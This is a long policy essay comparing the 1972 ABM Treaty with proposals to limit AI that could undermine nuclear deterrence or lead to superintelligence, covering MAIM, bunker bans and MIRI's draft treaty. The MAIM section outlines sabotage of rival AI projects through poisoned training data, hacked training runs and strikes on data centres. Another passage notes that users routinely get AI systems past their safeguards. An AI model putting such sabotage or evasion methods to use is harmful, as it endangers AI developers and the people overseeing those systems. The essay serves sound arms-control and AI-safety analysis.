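Biden's forecast came true, but he may have been right for the wrong reason. Putin's 2000 warning came partly true, mostly during a war that had little to do with missile defence. Bush's expectation of a friendlier Russia was right for several years and then badly wrong.

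Nobody can know how offensive forces would have developed if the treaty had survived. It would probably have survived only with something like Clinton's proposed amendment, which would have allowed a defence in Alaska that China might have found just as worrying. The record does show that the treaty was not enough to stop an offensive build-up, and that one did not promptly follow the US withdrawal.

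If the treaty had survived, it would have kept a legal limit on what the United States could build next, including the ban on weapons in space. The loss of that limit probably best explains why 44 unreliable interceptors could worry governments with hundreds or thousands of warheads, since Moscow and Beijing were planning against later systems. This explanation is hard to test because a government that prepares for the worst can justify almost any new weapon by pointing to what its rival might build, as American planners did when they overrated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the 1970s.

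## AI capabilities that could threaten nuclear retaliation, 2018–2026

Missile defences worry a rival mainly because they could stop the missiles that survive a first strike. AI could also weaken a rival's ability to retaliate by helping an attacker find missile submarines and mobile launchers, build interceptors more cheaply, or cut the links between the rival's leaders and their nuclear forces. These uses are the closest AI equivalents to the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union limited in 1972.

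### A tracking system that almost works

As early as the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile ICBMs. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the project and reports on three workshops held in 2017 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The participants, who specialised in nuclear weapons or AI, broadly agreed that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040 but disagreed about how.

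One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a country track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the rival could prevent this. Small changes to its input can fool a machine-learning system, so the rival could learn to disguise its launchers.

Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system could be dangerous even if it did not work, because a rival that believed it worked might build more weapons or feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. They thought a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that fully worked, and that the riskiest period would come just after AI made a new capability possible, when mistakes were most likely. Unreliable American interceptors had worried Moscow and Beijing in the same way.

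Most participants at the third workshop doubted that governments could or should apply arms control to AI itself. Some thought this would require unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers. But participants at an earlier workshop thought governments could monitor and limit the satellites, aircraft or drones that a tracking system needs to carry its sensors. The ABM Treaty similarly limited launchers and radars but not computers.

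### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

In June 2026, Pimpale argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost, more than physics, has kept nuclear powers from disarming one another. Pimpale estimated that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%. The country with the best AI could then afford satellites to watch the oceans, drones to follow submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors, while a rival with weaker AI would still be paying the old prices.

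Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, put this in terms of the cost-exchange ratio from the Cold War debate over missile defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence cannot keep up. The advantage would reverse if the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would only match the missile's price, and the defence would still spend more than the attacker if it had to fire several interceptors at each warhead.

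The tenfold saving is also hard to get from the figures he cites. He examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales took 21 to 22 per cent, and building and launching the products took the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold saving, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

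Pimpale argued that AI could also reduce some production costs, because production spending pays partly for engineers and quality checks, and suppliers' prices include the cost of their own research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He expected larger savings on military products, which need more paperwork and staff with security clearances. He did not assume better robots, which could cut costs further. A tenfold fall in costs is therefore possible, but only if AI transforms suppliers and factories as well as design offices. Pimpale acknowledged that AI was much less mature in other branches of engineering than in software.

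Pimpale also doubted that a treaty could prevent the danger. Governments could in principle cap satellites, interceptors or the compute used for military research, but he saw no reason for the leading country to sign. In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he wrote that the leader would bargain from the strength it expected to have later, so the lagging country might have to give up natural resources, access to its markets or its claims in space. The leader might make its promises credible by offering collateral, such as military technology that the other side would receive if the leader cheated.

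The Pentagon expected to lead in missile defense, but it accepted strict limits under the ABM Treaty when Congress would not pay for a large system. The treaty is therefore a partial counterexample to the idea that governments won't limit technologies in which they expect to lead. A government may also want limits while it is unsure who will lead, and Pimpale was very uncertain whether the United States or China would.

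### Fearon's case that mutual vulnerability will last

The political scientist James Fearon argued against such forecasts in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, but Fearon used the term for everything from existing models to superintelligence. He argued that AGI would end mutual vulnerability only if it let its owner destroy a nuclear rival's whole arsenal in a first strike or stop almost everything the rival fired back, and he thought both unlikely.

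His main reason was that nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Thousands of sensors, weapons, programs and people would have to work together at the first attempt. AI could improve the simulations, but these would still depend on guesses about the rival's forces, and nobody could tell whether the resulting estimate of success was reliable. An attacker could practise parts of the plan, for instance by tracking its own submarines, but it could not practise against deceptions the rival had kept secret.

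Even without AGI, the threatened country could add to the uncertainty by building decoys, disconnecting its command networks from outside systems, and choosing patrol routes at random. It could also develop ways to deliver nuclear weapons that avoid missile defences, as Russia has done with its nuclear-powered torpedo. For these reasons, Fearon did not expect even a huge economic lead to let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

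He conceded that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against countries' current forces. Countries would respond by building and hiding more weapons, which would be costly and could create new dangers. He also accepted that each side's fear of the other could lead to war in an intense crisis.

Fearon and Pimpale were partly answering different questions, since Pimpale focused on what a leading country could afford and Fearon on how certain it could be of success. Cheaper hardware would let that country buy more sensors and interceptors, but it still could not fully rehearse an attack. They disagreed more directly about whether a threatened country could respond in time. Fearon thought it would have many effective ways to respond, while Pimpale estimated that an attacker might need only two to five years after gaining a large enough AI lead and could adapt faster than the defender.

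Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani reached conclusions close to Fearon's in a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. They thought AI was more likely to start an arms race than to end nuclear deterrence. But Lalwani said a very rapid advance in AI could change that assessment, because many countermeasures take time.

Even if Fearon was right about the technology, governments might want limits. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stressed that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Each government's fear of what the other might build would be enough for a bargain like the ABM Treaty.

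### Missile submarines

Missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and the submarines are built to be quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard for other submarines to detect that some have collided. AI might help a searcher by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, wrote that new technologies could together make it possible to track submarines and mobile launchers persistently. They added that the same technologies could help the defender deceive an attacker, communicate and detect an attack.

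An attacker would have to find every submarine, so even a small chance of missing each one matters. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, the probability of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

| Chance of finding each submarine | All ten found | All three found, if only three are at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 73% |
| 95% | 60% | 86% |
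| 99% | 90% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% |

At 90 per cent, one of the ten submarines escapes on average. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Stopping all 200 would take 800 interceptors, at four per warhead. The last column helps explain why Pimpale worried most about a surprise attack in peacetime, when many submarines are in port.

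Real detections would not be independent, because a new sensor that worked against one submarine might work against them all. The chance of finding all ten could therefore be almost as high as the chance of finding one. Similarly, one successful deception could hide the whole fleet.

Forecasts of how well AI will detect submarines vary widely. Chinese defence researchers calculated that an AI system for hunting submarines could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent, according to the South China Morning Post. The system uses data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, so its operators would presumably need to know roughly where to search. Stefanick (2025) expects protection to improve faster than the threat, because a navy can use the same technologies to guard its own submarines. He thinks submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. But protection has lagged before.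 The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

The United States and China could promise not to follow each other's missile submarines with drones, or to keep sensor networks out of agreed patrol areas. Both would gain some security, because both rely partly on submarines to retaliate. But the United States might think it would have the advantage if neither side limited its searches, because its submarines have direct access to two oceans while Chinese ones generally stay closer to China. China can use sensors in those waters to protect its own submarines and would not want to remove them.

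Navies also need the same sensors and software to find attack submarines. Banning the AI that analyses data from drones and sensors would weaken naval defence, so an agreement would have to limit where the drones or sensors operate. Even that limit would be hard to verify under water.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis. AI is well suited to looking for these trucks, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and other data than its analysts can examine. If AI narrowed down a truck's location, an attacker would need fewer weapons to destroy it.

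Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the launcher can drive away while a weapon is on its way. RAND calculated that an attacker would need three to five submarine-launched warheads, depending on their size, for a high chance of destroying one launcher. It would need fewer if its weapons were based much closer.

MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* found that simple changes in how crews operate could protect mobile launchers today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future even as satellites improve. Lalwani's examples include netting over roads, decoy vehicles and short moves under heavy cloud. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's.

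A ban on tracking mobile launchers by satellite would suit China far better than the United States, which has none. The United States also wants to track mobile launchers in smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea. The two governments could not easily separate this tracking from other uses of satellites, because the same kinds of satellite follow armies and fleets and have verified arms agreements since 1972.

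Geist and Lohn suggested a more practical limit, under which governments would agree not to base or deploy weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Each government could check where the other's weapons were. The United States would have to keep some ships, aircraft or missiles farther from China, although it might want them close by to defend its allies. It would probably ask for something in return, such as similar limits on Chinese weapons near American nuclear bases.

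### Interceptors

Cheaper and better missile interception is the AI capability most like what the ABM Treaty limited. AI could help predict a warhead's path, distinguish it from decoys and design lighter interceptors. In his longer essay, Pimpale called missile defence the part that "makes the whole scheme viable", because a first strike would probably miss some weapons. He thought a superpower with a large enough AI lead might be able to afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

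Winter-Levy and Lalwani thought the attacker would keep the advantage over missile defences. An AI system for recognising decoys would have to learn from reliable examples, and the attacker could hide its decoys or make them look different in tests. New defences also take years to build, which gives the attacker time to add warheads or change how it delivers them.

The United States and China could forgo interceptors in orbit and cap the number on the ground. They would not have to limit AI, and each could use its own satellites and radars to look for large deployments. China would clearly gain, because it has long worried about American defences. The United States would have to give up much of what President Trump ordered for Golden Dome, but it might still benefit if the agreement slowed China's nuclear build-up. The agreement would also benefit the United States if AI made shields cheap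 enough for China to build one, since American retaliation would then be at risk too. Washington had much less reason to fear a Russian shield when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

AI could make ballistic missile interceptors harder to distinguish from ordinary air defences. A software update might help an existing radar tell warheads from decoys without changing anything a satellite could photograph. The 1997 agreements between the United States and Russia relied on flight tests to make a similar distinction. A military that could improve its software in simulations would need fewer flight tests, though it would still need some to be confident that the software worked.

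### Nuclear command networks

An attacker might also try to stop a rival from ordering retaliation by interfering with the command networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) treats such interference as one of three main ways in which new technologies affect strategic stability. The other two are making a first strike easier and protecting the ability to retaliate.

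Winter-Levy considered cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command networks, and the hardest to assess. The American network contains more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. An intruder could not safely test its software on a rival's network, because discovery might look like the start of a first strike. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders are to open if they judge that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

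The two countries' interests are more alike on nuclear command communications than on launchers or interceptors. Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces may launch on early warning or give local commanders more authority to fire. Either response endangers both countries, including the one with the better AI.

The United States and China could promise not to intrude into each other's nuclear command networks or interfere with early-warning satellites. Ellison and colleagues proposed that Europe and China discuss space-based warning and command systems. The ABM Treaty contains a narrower precedent, a promise not to interfere with the satellites and other sensors used to verify it. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposed technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation,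 in addition to pledges of human control over nuclear use.

Neither government could easily verify a promise to stay out of the other's networks. Both have reason to spy on each other's networks, and an intruder who can copy information may also be able to disrupt the network. Some satellites and communications systems also serve conventional forces, so in a war an enemy might attack them for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

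### Guarantees built into chips

Limits on submarine-tracking drones or interceptors address threats that governments can already identify. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also considered unforeseen weapons that AI might invent. They described a "sovereignty guarantee", a state's assurance that its AI work will not threaten other states' security, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The state could otherwise continue to develop and benefit from AI.

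For known technologies such as advanced missile defence, Aarne and Petrie thought an ordinary treaty might be enough, and noted that one had existed before. Restricting unforeseen weapons would be much harder, because other countries would eventually have to monitor a state's entire research system. They thought such monitoring might become possible if AI did most research and ran on specially equipped chips.

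Each AI chip would come with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. This processor would check how the owner used the chip. It could prove to another government that the owner had followed an agreed rule, ideally without revealing the research. In a stricter version, it would also block work that broke the rule.

The arrangement would need several things that do not yet exist:

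- **A design that rivals trust.** They could develop it together, or each could supply a guarantee processor and have the chip shut down if the two disagreed.
- **Supervised production.** Representatives of each side would watch the factories, and independent testers would examine finished chips.
- **A register of chips.** An international body would track chip factories, AI chips and data centres, including older chips without the mechanism.
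- **Active intelligence work.** National agencies would look for secret factories, stockpiles and data centres.

Aarne and Petrie suggested that testers examine about one finished chip in 1,000 in great detail. If someone secretly put 1,000 altered chips into production, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one. With 100 altered chips, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Other checks would add protection, and a large secret research programme would need many chips. But a single compromised chip might be enough to extract a powerful AI model and run it elsewhere.

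The rule itself may be the biggest obstacle, because a chip can count calculations much more easily than it can identify their purpose. Aarne and Petrie acknowledged that a chip could not easily detect whether the drone it controlled was dropping packages or bombs, and they called verification of such a guarantee "extremely challenging", particularly in the long term. It would be harder still to judge whether a study of ocean noise would help a navy to find submarines or to hide them, and the same study might do both.

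The leading country would prefer a sovereignty guarantee to most alternatives, because it could keep its lead. A lagging country would take a greater risk, because by the time AI produced a threatening weapon that the agreement had not foreseen, it might have lost the economic and military strength it needed to demand new terms. Aarne and Petrie therefore thought that lagging countries might use their bargaining power early to seek limits on general AI capability.

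## Proposals that rivals forgo superintelligence, 2023–2026

Limits on particular weapons would still leave each country free to develop AI that might invent new ones. Some researchers have therefore asked whether rivals could forgo superintelligence, or at least the race to build it first. Besides military advantage, many of them worry that people could lose control of such a system. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In late 2025 tens of thousands signed another, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite both statements and try to show what a prohibition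 would look like in practice.

Other writers propose that countries give up something else, such as attacking each other's AI projects or defending against those attacks. The table compares the main proposals with the treaty.

| Proposal | What countries forgo | What stays vulnerable | Who is bound | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nationwide missile defences | Both populations | United States and Soviet Union | No end date, six months' notice |
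| Mutual assured AI malfunction | A bid for dominance through AI | AI projects | Nobody formally | Until rivals can develop superintelligence under joint supervision |
| Ban on hardened data centres | Data centres in bunkers or submarines | AI projects | Countries that sign | Not specified |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | AI facilities of any country that cheats | United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | No end date, 12 months' notice |
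| Mutual restraint and resilience | Attacks on the rival's AI projects | As little as possible | United States and China, by pledge | The transition to superintelligence |
| Restraint measures | Using AI to threaten a rival's survival | Depends on the measure | United States alone | Perhaps until rivals catch up |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States and China already restrain each other much as nuclear powers do. Neither can safely let the other build superintelligence alone, because a rival that lost control of the system would endanger everyone, and one that kept control might dominate everyone else. Each would therefore sabotage the other's project before it was finished, so neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They called this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after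 nuclear mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sought above all to deter recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. In its example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

A worried government would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders to tamper with the training data, or hack the training run so that the finished system performed poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the owner might blame bad luck. If that failed, the government could openly attack cooling systems and power stations with cyberweapons, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

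Hendrycks and colleagues described this standoff as already existing in 2025. They thought it required only a shared understanding that each side could and would disable a threatening project, without lengthy treaty negotiations. But they recommended agreements to make it safer, including inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They expected the standoff to be temporary. Once relations had improved, the two countries could develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

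MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. It depends on each country being able and willing to strike first, whereas the ABM Treaty protected each country's ability to strike back. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is a threat of pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them.

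### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier argued that the threat was not believable. They said neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither was likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, and there was no obvious threshold for striking. Each would watch the other with growing suspicion, and a mistake could start the war that the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

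They also thought the punishment was too light to deter a country, which would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined country to spend time and money on protection, and that rivals could push it towards safer methods by reserving their harshest threats for recursive self-improvement. They also see no need for an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. That is weak evidence, since a rival might have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The argument about time and money is better, but it only supports the claim that sabotage would slow a race, not that it would prevent one.

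Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated the chance that the whole mechanism would work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he considered the case in which the United States leads and China responds, and gave a probability to each step:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
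- If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, and adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39 per cent, while subtracting ten would lower it to 15. The calculation may also understate the chance of successful deterrence, because the second step requires actual attacks. China would have nothing to attack if the United States decided not to race because it expected sabotage.

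Delaney found the second step difficult partly because AI progress has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, never giving China a clear moment to act. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. But China could start with small acts of sabotage, which would show what it would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate.

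He considers separately whether anyone should want MAIM. Someone who thinks researchers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get that pause, but someone who thinks the problem is manageable, or that nuclear war would be worse than almost anything else, would not.

### A ban on hardened data centres

MAIM can last only while AI projects remain easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues cited the ABM Treaty as an example of rivals deliberately preserving a vulnerability, and suggested "formal understandings" that neither side would fortify its data centres. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) mentioned a more specific version, an international ban on data centres in submarines or bunkers. They raised it in one of about 400 research questions and did not work out its terms. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research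 Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

Of all the proposals, this comes closest to what the treaty did. A bunker, like an interceptor, harms nobody by itself, but a rival fears what its owner could do once protected. A large underground data centre would also take years to build, as a missile-defence radar did, so the rival would have some chance of noticing it early. (A data centre on a submarine would be much harder to find.)

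The ban might also be easy to accept, because neither country has much reason to build such bunkers yet. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that putting a leading data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be harder still. They still wanted the two countries to reach an understanding, because even a rumour of a bunker could alarm a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1972 to give up nationwide missile defences that neither could readily build.

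Whether the ban would make an attack less likely depends partly on timing. Suppose a government believes that domination by its rival would be ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking the rival's data centre, including the risk of a wider war. It would gain by attacking whenever it put the chance of domination above 10 per cent. Say it puts the chance at 20 per cent. If the rival is about to move the project into a bunker, the government has to attack now or lose the opportunity. If the project has to stay above ground, the government can wait for better evidence, and four times out of five it will find no reason to attack.

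Waiting for more evidence helps only if it arrives in time. If recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within weeks, a government that saw a 20 per cent chance of this would have reason to attack immediately, and the ban would have kept the target vulnerable. David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors on the draft agreement, has argued that the process might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years.

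The ban's effect also depends on what data centres are used for. In Schelling's theory, leaving cities exposed made war less likely, while leaving missiles exposed made it more likely. A data centre that only trains new models is more like a city, because its owner could still fire every missile after losing it. But if armed forces came to rely on the same data centres to defend networks, direct drones or plan operations, an enemy could weaken those forces by striking the data centres first. An agreement to leave them unprotected would then make a crisis more dangerous.

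The treaty's negotiators handled a similar problem by allowing each country to defend one field of ICBMs. An AI agreement could allow bunkers for military computing up to a certain size. But interceptors around a missile field could not protect a distant city, whereas a protected military data centre could also train new models.

Under a ban on bunkers, countries could still protect their AI projects by spreading training across many smaller sites or improving their computer security. They could hardly promise to leave their systems open to hackers, because terrorists might then steal the most dangerous models. Barnett and Scher note that MAIM requires security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for a rival government to get in. They also ask whether sabotage would keep working, since the victim can repair the weakness each attack exposes.

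A ban on bunkers would probably make the rivalry more stable while AI projects were still mostly research and progress was slow enough to monitor. The ban would become riskier as armed forces grew more dependent on AI, and governments would then also have the most reason to want bunkers.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, proposed in November 2025 that countries not develop superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades. They defined it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, they based the main limits on the computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations.

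| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10^23 | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft's ceiling allows, and the largest training runs of 2025 probably took at least 100 times as much as the ceiling. Under the draft, anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The ABM Treaty's rule on the location of radars worked in much the same way.

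To enforce the ceiling, countries would have to find their AI chips and move any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations but four years to reach 10^24. Small companies and universities could therefore keep some chips without supervision, and a cheat would need either many more chips or a long time. A companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give countries 120 days to collect their chips.

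Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would have taken about 240 times as many at the start. The parties could lower the limits to compensate, but within three years one chip could do what 16 could at the start.

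The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, research on methods of training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The ABM Treaty did not restrict research, so these measures would be much more intrusive than anything either superpower accepted in 1972.

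The draft repeats the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other remote sensors. It also lets a country leave for almost the same reason, that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it makes leaving far harder. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, it was free to build the defences it had given up. A country leaving this agreement would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips during the 12-month notice period. Other countries could still attack its facilities afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

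Enforcement is also harsher than under the ABM Treaty, which set no penalty for violations. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could seize chips, sabotage a project or bomb it, and the other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. MAIM would in effect become the agreement's last resort.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already criticised a moratorium because they thought that armed forces would want exactly the capabilities it prohibited, and that any treaty would be "toothless" without verification and the threat of force. The draft provides for both. But a nuclear power that had just lost its data centres to an air strike might well retaliate, even if it had signed the treaty, so the doubts about whether anyone would dare to carry out MAIM's threats apply here too.

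The draft's inspection rules are also weak. Before inspectors could visit a suspected secret site, a council that at first included only the United States and China would have to agree unanimously, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence, regular access to declared facilities and reports from whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. The companion draft instead lets a 15-country council order inspections by majority vote. This would make inspections harder to obstruct, but Washington and Beijing would probably be less willing to accept it.

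Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt financial markets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would be intolerable. Readers who think the risk is much lower will see an agreement that gives up a great deal. They also admit that neither government was worried enough to sign, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as emergency hotlines. But delay also carries risks. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not clearly speed up AI research enough to need close monitoring in everyday use, and AI progress since then has made that assumption less safe.

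### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress, and the United States would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, the United States would prepare its society to withstand cyberattacks, engineered diseases and accidents involving AI. It would also hide, disperse and harden its data centres.

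He defends the hardening with the same Cold War history that Hendrycks and colleagues use against it. In his view, peace depended on forces that could survive an attack, so AI projects should be able to survive one too. Both sides are partly right, because nuclear stability required exposed cities as well as protected missiles. The disagreement is about which of the two an AI project resembles. Protecting a project would reassure rivals if it is mainly a means of defence, but alarm them if it is mainly a bid for dominance.

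Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", sooner in some fields than in others, with discoveries taking years to test and manufacture. He therefore does not expect anyone to achieve dominance in a single leap, and no government would face a moment when it had to attack or surrender. The more serious dangers would build up gradually, many of them from criminals, terrorists or malfunctioning systems that neither rival government controlled.

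Hendrycks and Khoja reject this view. The leading companies are planning to automate AI research, and a country that succeeded could pull far ahead even if it started with a lead of only a few months. They argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. They also warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. If they are right about how quickly a lead could grow, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it was most needed.

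Mazarr also wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese projects while concealing parts of its own, and these aims conflict. If China also concealed parts of its projects, both countries would know less and have more reason to suspect a secret breakthrough. The ABM Treaty addressed this problem by prohibiting deliberate concealment from the satellites used to check compliance. A version of his plan with hardened data centres in declared locations would lose some protection but avoid much of the suspicion.

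### Promises by the leading country

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do alone to avoid a preventive war by its rivals. The United States would try to convince them that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they had less reason to attack. It would not have to give up powerful AI.

Words alone would not be convincing, because an aggressive government would say the same things. International relations scholars therefore look for costly signals, actions that an insincere government would find too expensive. Patell and Guest found that many of the usual signals fail here. Suppose that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive government. If it spends 10 on reassurance, waits until it has the AI and then attacks, it still comes out 90 ahead. Money it has already spent gives it no reason to hold back. A penalty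 for breaking its promise could change its decision, but only if the penalty exceeded 100.

The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country made vastly richer and stronger by AI. There is also a type shift problem, because a sincere president may leave office or may change after gaining so much power.

One of their more inventive answers is to put American chips in another country. The United States could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Schelling compared nuclear deterrence to the old practice of exchanging hostages, which this proposal revives. Like the ban on bunkers, it relies on leaving valuable computers within another country's reach. The United States might recapture the chips, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which would be harder than doing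 either alone.

Another option is a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make an attack difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted one. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, or engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Neither is reliable yet. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret system lacked the safeguard. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make a scientific discovery that people could use to build them, or help build a successor without the same limits.

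Some steps would need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike of any kind. Patell and Guest expect each of these to reassure rivals only slightly, but point out that slight reassurance might be enough. If a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use the power to destroy other governments, the combined danger is about 12 per cent. Persuading the rival that the last chance is only 30 per cent would bring the total below 8. The government in the earlier example, which would attack at anything above 10 per cent, would attack in the first case but not in the second.

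Delaney doubts that anything the United States did beforehand could bind it once it became dominant, because other countries could no longer pressure it. Hendrycks and Khoja say more bluntly that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances". Patell and Guest largely agree about the extreme case, in which a rival is certain that the United States will become dominant and wants to destroy it. Their proposal is more useful when a rival is unsure, though that uncertainty may shrink as AI improves.

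The ABM Treaty required much less trust than an agreement to forgo superintelligence would. When the United States withdrew, Russia could still have destroyed it in retaliation for a nuclear attack, so Russia's survival had never depended on the United States keeping to the treaty.

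## How AI differs from missile defences as something to limit

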